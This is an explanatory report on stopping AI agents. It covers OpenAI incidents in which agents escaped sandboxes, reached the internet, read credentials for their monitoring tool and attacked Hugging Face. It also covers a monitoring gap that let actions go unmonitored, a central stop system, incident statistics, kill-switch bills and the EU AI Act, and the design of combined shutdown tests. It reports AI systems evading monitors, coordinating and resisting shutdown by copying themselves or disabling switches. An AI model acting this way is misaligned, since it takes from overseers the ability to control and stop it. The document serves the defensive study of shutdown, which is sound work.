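The remedies were soon used in a new escape. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours.

In July, eleven days passed between the agents' first internet access after the rebuild and the moment responders began to end the runs. In September, it took two and a half hours, so by that measure OpenAI had become about a hundred times faster. The comparison rests on only two incidents, though, and the September agent may have been easier to notice. Two and a half hours is also much longer than the hour that the new rule allows. The rule may not have been broken, because part of the delay may have come before the alert or after the decision to stop. To know which part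 to improve, an operator has to record the time before the alert, the time from the alert to the decision, and the time after the decision.

OpenAI then suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed both on 1 October, after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its services. Some of these flaws and errors let the agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

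This was a much better basis for a restart than the one in July, when OpenAI had closed the routes that agents had already used. But the company said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. Routes that take more effort could remain. The exercise tested whether agents could get out, but it did not test how completely OpenAI could stop them once they had.

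OpenAI described the new arrangements in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a 23 October post about offline training environments and the search for ways out of them. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and an unmonitored action never starts the 30-minute clock. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

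### Control Room

In November, OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room and said that it was already in use across its research infrastructure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier, which links it to an approved safety case.
2. The job attaches the identifier to each request it sends to a model.
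3. Before answering, the software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces no more output.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the software that runs the model caches recent permissions instead of checking them again for every request. If Control Room itself fails, models stop producing output. HSE would call this a safe failure, though it would interrupt legitimate research.

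Control Room could have prevented the mistake behind the forgotten checkpoint. On 23 July, responders had to find every running version of the model, and any they missed kept running. Under Control Room, a job that has not registered should get no output, so staff do not need to find it. Khan applied the same principle by putting agents on a network where they could reach only the gate's address. The protection works only if all the software that runs models is connected to Control Room and no job can use another job's identifier.

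The system suspends only the model. The job's own code keeps running, and the suspension does not affect administrator accounts or programs on other companies' servers. If Control Room had existed on 19 July, it could have cut off the agents' models in 35 seconds, but responders would still have had to find 22 administrator accounts. A test of this component alone would correctly pass as soon as the model stopped producing output. Neither OpenAI's plan nor the later accounts describe a test that combines this layer with revocation and network isolation.

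### What happened in 1,213 other incidents

OpenAI's July stop is one case, chosen because it went badly and because the company published an unusually full record. Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contains 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, coded the other 1,400, and then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 for analysis.

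Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded each incident without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided some of the hardest cases personally.

In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. This does not mean that 80% had no usable stop. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped the system and did not, as at OpenAI on 27 June. In the other 632, which make up 52% of all 1,213 incidents, a stop was conceivable but not available:

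| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| No stop was available, mainly because legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| No stop was available, mainly because the technology was missing | 126 |

Authority was therefore the missing element in 80% of the 632 incidents without an available stop. Most stops that did occur came from institutions, such as a company withdrawing its product or a regulator suspending a permit. Technical cut-offs that acted in real time accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops.

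The pattern reverses for systems that act over several steps with little supervision, which Perez calls agentic. Authority was missing in five incidents, and technology was missing in 30. But only six of those 30 involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Six cases are far too few to show what usually prevents an operator from stopping a system like the retailer's.

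### How far to trust the coding

Perez openly reports the data's weaknesses. The two language models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but most of the answers were "nothing", so two coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That implies chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement.

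The models agreed in only 60% of incidents (kappa = 0.32) on whether a stop would have been possible. The study's most striking result, the distinction between missing authority and missing technology, has no agreement figure because Perez recorded it only after resolving the disagreements.

Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The sample was deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower. Two language models trained on much the same text can make the same errors, just as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared faults.

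One coding rule strongly affects the result. Perez classified harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in authority, because victims lack a legal remedy that works across borders. Perez also noted in the rules that no reliable technology exists to screen such content in advance. A coder who considered the lack of technology the main obstacle would move many incidents from the 506 to the 126.

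It is also hard to separate cases where a stop was unavailable from cases where it was unused. Perez uses COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending, as an example of missing authority. But courts heard challenges to it and did not halt it, so one could argue that a stop was available but unused. A Tesla whose Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry counts as an example of missing technology, although the car had brakes but lacked a way to detect the danger in time.

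The finding that nothing stopped most of these systems is much more robust, because resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share from 80% to about 86%. But "missing authority" generally means that nobody could compel a stop, and a willing operator might still have been able to carry one out. The study is therefore good evidence about why harmful systems keep running, but weak evidence about whether shutdown layers work once someone uses them.

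It provides even less information about using several layers together, because each incident receives a single code for what stopped it. OpenAI's shutdown in July involved terminating runs, deleting accounts, blocking traffic and suspending models, all of which would have to fit into one category. The choice of category would also be debatable, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems, while OpenAI's agents stayed active and later attacked OpenAI's infrastructure. The May version of the database doesn't include these events because it predates them.

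### Stops that leave no record

A database of harms, like accident reports, mostly leaves out the stops that worked. Perez acknowledges this and notes that the database includes some near harms but does not label them consistently.

The effect could be large. Suppose operators face 1,000 dangerous situations and stop the system in time in 700. If 5% of those successes and 80% of the 300 failures become public, the database will contain 35 successes and 240 failures. Operators would then have failed in 87% of the recorded incidents, but in only 30% of all the situations they faced. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the 80% in Perez's data can't be used as a failure rate for shutdown mechanisms.

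Companies occasionally disclose stops that they made quietly. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI reported that it had halted access to a persistent internal model after the model took actions that users had not authorised. The company added evaluations, rebuilt part of its monitoring and later restored access with restrictions.

Causes can stay hidden even when an incident is public. The technical report gives the times of OpenAI's actions to the minute, but doesn't explain why staff let the run continue on 27 June or how they later found the forgotten checkpoint. Those explanations would help another operator more than the exact number of deleted accounts. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations since July about unauthorised activity by its agents. Unless OpenAI or those organisations publish what happened, nobody else can learn which shutdown layers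 were used in those cases or whether they worked.

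## What laws, standards and guidance require to be tested

OpenAI built Control Room by choice. When two members of the US House of Representatives proposed a compulsory kill switch in July 2026, no law required developers of powerful models to keep a working way to stop them, according to Ted Lieu's office in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Several bills, laws, standards and guidance documents deal with the subject, some older than that proposal. For each, an operator needs to know whether a shutdown capability must exist, whether anyone must test it, and whether anyone must test the layers together. Most deal only with whether the capability must exist, whereas the offshore rules specify the pressure a closed ram must hold and for how many minutes.

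### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and the U.S. House of Representatives recorded it as H.R. 9917. The secretary of homeland security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would have 90 days after enactment to write a rule. The rule would require companies to maintain the technical capability to:

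- stop inference
- end users' access to the technology
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the technology down.

The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, or a product that contains such a system. It must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. CISA would revise these definitions annually. The bill would not cover the retailer in the running example, but it probably would cover the provider of the retailer's model.

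The first three capabilities all belong to one of the six layers, suspension of the model. The fourth could extend beyond that layer, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to act autonomously. But the bill does not define "shut down", so it would be reasonable for a provider to read it as switching off the model everywhere, or for an inspector to expect it to also include ending the agents' processes and revoking their credentials.

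A company that lacked the required capabilities could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, but only if somebody noticed that they were missing. For the smallest company covered, 250 days at that rate would use up a year's revenue from the technology. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not require testing, and it sets no test interval, method or pass criterion. One could argue that a company cannot "maintain" a capability without checking it from time to time. The bill would require CISA to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, and these standards could include tests.

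Another clause weakens the incentive to look for hidden faults. Under the bill, a breach caused by a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This sensibly lets a company that tests regularly report and repair faults without being punished. But because the 30 days start at discovery, a company that never tests its switch can have a fault for years without committing a violation. Read literally, the clause even covers a switch that fails during an emergency, as long as the company repairs it within 30 days.

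### An audit after the emergency

The bill does require a check after the government orders a shutdown. The secretary may order the company to take proportionate action after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must verify that the company has complied through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

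This inspection examines a real stop and could be thorough, but it checks compliance with the order, so it covers only what the order covers. Suppose the secretary orders the retailer's provider to stop inference. The provider does so, and an inspector confirms that the model produces no output. Overnight, the delivery company processes the booking that C had already placed, and the lorry still arrives even though everyone has complied.

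The bill is also vague about time. It sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, and the company must preserve the records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". It does give a company 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, which stays in force meanwhile. The bill does not require anyone to check that the model stays off. Preserving the weights is necessary for an investigation, but it also leaves everything needed to restart the model, which is presumably why OpenAI locked its model files in July.

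It is unclear whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's July incident. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left their sandbox. The bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but does not define the "other structured testing" it also excludes.

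Because of the exclusion, the company does not have to report an incident if an agent sabotages a shutdown during a drill, so it has less reason to avoid difficult drills. But the government and other operators might never learn the result.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked the attempt. According to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026), Kennedy said companies, not the government, would be responsible for using the switch. He did not describe any duty to test it.

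Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. The bill concerns organisations that use AI agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding agents, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

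This bill comes closer than the other two to what a combined shutdown needs, because it begins with a continuous inventory. OpenAI missed a version of its model in July because nobody had identified it, and no switch would have helped. But the sponsors describe four separate tasks, and an organisation could do each of them well and still fail to stop C. The inventory might list all three agents, and the identity service might revoke any delegation on request but still calculate the effects of two revocations separately. The sponsors' summary mentions no tests, though NIST could write one for this into the standards.

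Two other proposals bear on shutdown less directly. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if a catastrophic risk were imminent, and would create licensed independent assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The assessors would examine how companies respond to the risks they detect, which could include watching a drill. A bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders would ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to his office. Developers would then need to show that a system lacks such an ability, but tests in which it never resists shutdown can only set an upper limit on how often it would.

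None of these bills looked close to passing in the autumn. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators of both parties expected no movement, and the House was due to be away from late September until after the November elections. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

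### California and continuing verification

California has considered a compulsory switch before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher safety bill in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", defined as ending the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives under the developer's control. This definition would probably have covered a forgotten checkpoint like OpenAI's, which made its coverage better than that of the federal bill, where "shut down" is undefined. SB 1047's definition did not cover work that the model's agents had already handed to somebody else.

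On 18 September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order that directs state agencies to convene experts to consider a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable ones. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that an independent organisation would verify the switch's efficacy "on an ongoing basis". This is the closest of the American proposals to a proof test, because the switch would be checked repeatedly, and not by the company itself.

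The order does not itself require anyone to install or test a switch. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the experts were to judge whether such a requirement would be feasible and effective, and to make recommendations by 16 November. Those recommendations would not be binding until the state changed its law.

Approving verifiers will also take time. California's SB 813, enacted in September, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, but the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. A related register of AI auditors is due by 1 December 2027. A switch that became compulsory early in 2027 might therefore go some months without an approved organisation to verify it.

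The value of the verification would depend on what "efficacy" means. Control Room would pass within 35 seconds if the verifier tested whether the model stops producing output, but that is a component test, and the same switch could fail a test of whether anything can still act on the model's earlier instructions. Newsom's order allows either reading, and an amended law would have to specify which one applies.

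The experts are also to consider expanding the definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report, to include loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack". California's definition would then cover that attack, which the federal bill might exclude because it began in a test.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it "in a safe state". High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. The retailer's stock-ordering agents would probably not count as high-risk, regardless of how many there were.

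Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against metrics they have set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include Article 14, which covers the stop procedure but doesn't itself require testing, so on a straightforward reading the provider has to test the stop procedure too.

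The Act does not set an interval for repeating the test. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and assess whether they still comply. This works reasonably well for accuracy, because a system in use keeps producing results to check. But a stop procedure produces no results unless someone uses it, so it can have a hidden fault while every monitored figure looks normal.

Article 14 doesn't mention multiple layers, but its phrase "in a safe state" could support requiring a combined test, because it describes the system's condition rather than whether a button works. If an agent system needs both process termination and revocation to become safe, testing either alone could hardly show that it halts safely. Whether C's queued booking matters depends on whether the provider counts the queue as part of "the system", and a provider has an obvious reason to exclude another company's queue.

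As of December 2026, none of these requirements is binding, so a provider can sell a high-risk system in Europe without having tested its stop button under the Act. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

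### Voluntary standards and guidance

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification from 2024, gives engineers more detail on the controllability of automated AI systems. Its scope covers observing a system's state, moving the system from one state to another, and transferring control between the system and a person or another controller, as well as ways to verify and validate that control. The emphasis on states is useful because a combined test has to check the end state. However, the stated scope does not mention several shutdown mechanisms operating together.

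The UK's National Cyber Security Centre addressed agents more directly in August 2026, with advice on interrupting their links to the infrastructure that runs their models. Operators who follow it have a reason to test with the model provider's help, but such guidance creates no legal duty.

A profile from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework to AI agents. It recommends automatic shutdowns when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to keep agents from getting around either. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises the profile for treating shutdown as though there were only one agent to stop. An agent may already have passed tasks and keys to other agents, and stopping the first agent does not stop the others.

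OpenAI's July incident supports this criticism, since much of what the agents left behind remained after their processes ended. The proposed remedy is a set of layers: a kill switch that records the agent's state, a control that reverses changes and isolates the agent, protection for messages between agents, and limits on how often an agent can act and how much it can spend.

The critique also promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, but a longer list isn't evidence that the controls work together. For example, isolating an agent could cut the connection needed to reverse its changes. The critique reasonably favours approval before an action over review afterwards, but in Khan's tests an approval step often held one action while a parallel one went ahead. Adding layers addresses the complaint that the Berkeley profile treats shutdown too simply, but it also creates more combinations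 to test.

### The dispute over mandatory switches

Opponents of a legal requirement doubt that a universal switch is practical. Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower, covering only large developers of very expensive systems. But it would also affect others, because if a hospital's prescription software runs on a covered model, stopping inference stops the software as well.

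Semafor says capable models can resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried all three. Those attempts show that a switch needs adversarial tests, but they are a weak argument against having one. Copies are the hardest case because a developer can stop inference on its own servers, but not on a stolen copy elsewhere or on a model whose weights it has released for anyone to download. The bill directs the secretary to consider how developers release weights when deciding what to cover, but this does not solve the problem.

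Shutting down an AI system can do damage even when the switch works. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports the objection that shutdown orders threaten business continuity. For example, the June order against Anthropic's models cut off users it was not aimed at.

The switch can also become a target, because whoever controls it can halt every business that depends on the model. A fail-safe design makes this easier in one respect. OpenAI's research models stop if Control Room goes down, so an attacker could halt them by breaking it, without gaining control of it. The federal bill would not create one switch for the whole industry. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would carry out orders itself and that the government would get no direct access to its servers. Each company would still need to protect its own switch from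 outsiders and from its own agents. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the tool that was monitoring them.

The sponsors' main reply is that the response would be graduated. Lieu argues that the June episode left the government with no option between doing nothing and a shutdown felt worldwide, and that it should not have to invent a procedure during an emergency. The bill requires an emergency order to be proportionate to the incident and lists measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

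That answers the worry about disruption well, but the bill's text is weaker than its sponsors' summary. Lieu's office says that developers would have to be able to throttle their systems. The bill itself places throttling in the graduated framework, which the secretary must only "consider" requiring, rather than among the four required capabilities. How graduated the response could be would therefore depend on a rule that CISA has yet to write. The answer also does little about stolen copies or attacks on the switch.

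Graduated measures also make testing harder. The framework lists seven measures, counting the three kinds of throttling separately. If the government could order any selection of them, there would be 127 combinations, although many would be pointless and some would conflict. Suppose the retailer's provider suspends its newest model and moves dependent services to the previous version to avoid disruption. This may be the right response if the new model was at fault. But if the danger lies in what C is doing with its delivery account, C will keep booking lorries using the older model, even though both measures worked as designed.

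### Answers to the three questions

For a bill, "yes" in the table means that the duty would exist if the bill became law.

| Text | Status | Must a shutdown capability exist? | Must anyone test it? | Must anyone test the layers together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced 23 July 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | No, but an audit follows an emergency order | No |
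| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 | Yes | Kennedy described no such duty | Kennedy described no such duty |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill introduced 9 September 2026 | Federal agencies and contractors would need controls over agents' access | The sponsors describe no such duty | The sponsors describe no such duty |
| California executive order | Issued 18 September 2026, recommendations due 16 November | No, experts were to consider it | No, experts were to consider continuing verification | No |
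| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Law, but these duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems where appropriate | Yes, before sale | Not explicitly |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary specification | No | No, but it covers verification | No |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre guidance | Advice from August 2026 | No, but it advises on what emergency controls should reach | No | No |
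| Berkeley profile | Voluntary guidance | No, but it recommends one | No | No |

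## How to test the layers together, and what a pass supports

An operator who wants a combined test has to design one, because none of these bills, laws and guides describes it. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published some relevant guidance, ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should check before a restart that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should also verify that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay resembles a combined test because it exposes several controls to the same sequence of events. But operators could complete the first check by testing each of the five components separately.

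A month earlier, Matthew Rogers, an industrial control systems specialist at CISA, had asked critical infrastructure operators for more. In MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, he warned that "short, isolated little tests" can suggest that everything works, and that only a test of the whole system shows whether it does.

For the retailer, such a test could have six steps:

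1. List every agent, credential, queue, timer and outside service.
2. Plant harmless tasks that will act later if the stop misses them.
3. Trigger the stop while the agents are in the middle of a job.
4. Have an observer outside the stopped system check coverage, the time limit, late effects and restarts.
5. Keep watching until the longest timer has run out.
6. Restore the system and confirm that every layer is ready to use again.

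The people involved should agree on the pass criteria first. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment. At the retailer, the network staff might count the test as passed once traffic stops, even though a lorry is still due in the morning.

### Finding everything that has to stop

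Zhu and Wang's checklist of things that can carry an agent's authority includes tasks, credentials, child processes, open sessions, reservations, failed requests waiting for a retry, and webhooks, which start a job when another system calls them. The retailer should record how long each item can last, because the longest of these times determines how long the observer has to watch.

Documentation alone is a poor basis for the list, since it describes what the agents were supposed to do. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the services company Concentrix recommends auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it, including what activates it and which other agents it interacts with. A 60-day audit could still miss a job that runs once a quarter.

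Other companies' records can fill some of the gaps. If C has opened an account with a second delivery company, the account may not appear in the retailer's systems, but an unexplained invoice could reveal it.

### Planting tasks for the stop to catch

*Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a drill for companies that let agents change their networks. An employee asks a test agent for several harmless simulated changes, including a message to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and the delegated tasks ended. The employee revokes the agent's credential before its fixed expiry time, because after that time nobody could tell whether revocation or expiry had ended the access.

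The planted tasks should be at different stages when the stop begins. As Zhu and Wang explain, an operator can often simply discard a task that an agent has only proposed. An accepted task may already have a place in a lasting queue, a running task may have passed on credentials, and a task that is about to finish may beat the stop. The retailer could plant these:

| Planted task | Stage | Sign that the stop missed it |
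|---|---|---|
| C has drafted a booking but not sent it | Proposed | The booking appears in the delivery company's queue |
| A booking to the retailer's own warehouse is waiting for the overnight run | Accepted | A lorry arrives |
| A program that C started tries C's key every hour from another machine | Running | The delivery company records a successful login |
| C is changing the address on a booking | About to finish | The address changes after the deadline |
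| A script will start if C stops sending a regular signal | Waiting for the stop | The script writes to an outside log |

The second task exposes a gap in the six layers, because none of them cancels a booking that the delivery company has accepted. The retailer's first combined test would probably fail even if every layer worked, and someone would then need to add cancellation to the procedure. The test booking has to look like any other, because special treatment by the delivery company would bypass the queue being tested. The test may waste one trip to the retailer's own warehouse, which is acceptable.

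The observer should also hide some tasks without telling the operator. A test that uses only listed tasks cannot measure how well responders find unlisted ones, which OpenAI had difficulty doing in July. Suppose the observer hides 20 tasks, and the responders find 18 of them and nine real leftovers that nobody knew about. If they also found 90% of the real leftovers, there were about ten, so about one remains. This estimate of what remains is too low if the agents conceal their work better than the observer does.

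Finally, one planted task should be certain to survive the stop, such as a booking made an hour later by a program unconnected to the agents. If the observer does not report this booking, they cannot see the queue properly, and their report of "no new bookings" cannot be relied on.

### Stopping the agents and watching from outside

Biyani and colleagues place each shutdown request a chosen fraction of the way through a recorded conversation, instead of after a set amount of time. A live test can use the steps of a booking to decide when to send each request. The retailer might stop C before C contacts the delivery company, after the company has checked C's authority but before it accepts the booking, and after acceptance. The middle point matters most because that is where Santos-Grueiro found that Kafka could still complete a write after revocation.

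All three agents should be working during the test. Homeland Security News Wire requires this in its stand-down drill and cites METR's investigation of the July incident. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A drill with one agent could not show whether others would take over its work. At the retailer, A might notice that C had stopped answering and book deliveries some other way.

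The observer should take evidence from places that the stop does not switch off, such as the provider's request log and the delivery company's queue. Lu requires that the verifier's criteria and records be protected from both the agents and the software that performs the shutdown. The observer's access should be read-only, so that an agent that captured this access could not use it to act. Lu adds that in a real emergency the checks should follow the stop, not delay it.

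The observer records when each layer took effect, because a single finishing time would hide a slow or broken layer. For comparison, in a real incident on 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a cyber evaluation, and it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. For the retailer, an hour would be soon enough to cancel a booking before the overnight run but far too slow to keep C from making new ones, so the test needs a separate deadline for each task.

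Suppose the stop begins at 4:30 p.m., the delivery company finishes its overnight run at 4 a.m., and C's longest-lived credential expires after 24 hours. The observer then has to watch until after 4:30 p.m. the next day. If evidence is missing at the end, the verdict is indeterminate, which does not count as a pass.

Restoring the system is part of the test, because a leftover task may start when the power or the network returns. Lu calls for a checked configuration and a review of any saved state before a restart. The retailer should issue new keys instead of reactivating the old ones, delete the surviving planted tasks and remove any exemption it made for the drill, just as a plant should remove a bypass after a test. It should then briefly test each layer on its own to confirm that it is ready, because the network staff, for example, may have lifted the block by hand in a way that keeps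 it from engaging next time.

### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

A combined test in which every layer works gives little evidence about a shutdown in which one layer fails. Since each of the six layers can work or fail, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible states. Combinatorial testing uses a small set of tests that together include every combination of any two conditions, or any three, and so on.

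The method rests on studies of how many conditions have to coincide to cause a software failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) review several of them in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. One study covered 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of the 342 software-related recalls, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and no failure needed more than four conditions. Kuhn (2012) gives an example that needed two in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*: a device failed when its altitude adjustment was zero and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

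In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues also found no failure that needed more than six conditions in 329 error reports from a NASA data system. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, this limit has since held for all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering combinations of four to six conditions when strong assurance is needed.

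The 97% is probably too high for shutdown layers. Two-thirds of the recalls were too vague to count, and the conditions in these studies were mainly settings and inputs, not failed safety controls. Another study that Kuhn and colleagues cite tested planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing pairs found over 80% of the faults in two categories, but only about half of those in the software's engine and interfaces. Shutdown layers affect each other mostly through interfaces, so the lower figure may be the better guide. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when the outcome depends on a sequence of events, as in a shutdown.

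### Six tests that cover every pair

These six tests are enough to cover every pair of the six layers. In each test, the test team secretly disables the layers marked "fails", and the operator then tries to use all six. None of the layers cancels the queued booking or deletes the known schedules, so the operator does both as well.

| Test | Stop message | Process termination | Revocation | Network isolation | Model suspension | Removal of computing power | Complete stop expected? |
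|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Yes |
| 2 | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | No, C's keys still work |
| 3 | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | No, C's keys still work |
| 4 | Fails | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Yes |
| 5 | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | No, C can change files on its server |
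| 6 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails | No, C can resume when the network returns |

Six layers form 15 pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 60 combinations to cover. In test 1, all six layers work, which covers the setting where both layers work for all 15 pairs. In the other five tests, each layer fails exactly three times. Any two sets of three tests out of five must overlap, so every pair fails together at least once. No two layers fail in the same three tests, so each layer in a pair also fails at least once while the other works. For example, process termination and network isolation both fail in test 2, only termination fails in tests 5 and 6, and only isolation fails in tests 3 and 4.

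In four of the tests, the correct result is an incomplete stop, and the observer passes if it reports this instead of calling the system quiescent. These runs therefore test the observer at least as much as the layers.

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty true-or-false conditions have more than a million combinations, but eight tests can cover every pair of values. Kuhn and colleagues cite a system with 20 inputs of ten values each, where 180 tests cover every pair even though there are 10²⁰ combinations. Some combinations may be impossible, such as a harness that responds to a message after its server has lost power. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) therefore defines coverage over valid combinations only.

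### What the six tests miss

Any three layers can work or fail in eight ways, and there are 20 groups of three, which makes 160 combinations. The six tests contain only 110 of them. In one of the missing 50, revocation works while termination and isolation both fail. Suppose C's harness responds to a refused key by automatically requesting a new one, and the identity service grants it. This happens only if C is still running and still connected. In the table, termination or isolation works whenever revocation does, so all six tests would miss this fault. An ordinary component test that revoked C's key during a job would find the fault.

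The table also has no test with exactly one or two failed layers, although these are the most likely failures if the layers are independent. Counting the state in which everything works, 22 states have at most two failures. If each layer failed independently in 1% of stops, all but about two stops in 100,000 would fall into one of these states. Shared causes make failures of three or more layers more common than that, but a sensible operator would still test the 22 states as well.

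With only six layers, an operator could test all 64 states, including the six component tests in which just one layer works. The obstacle is the wait for the longest timer. If each run takes a day, the full set takes 64 days unless the operator runs several copies of the system in parallel or speeds up their clocks.

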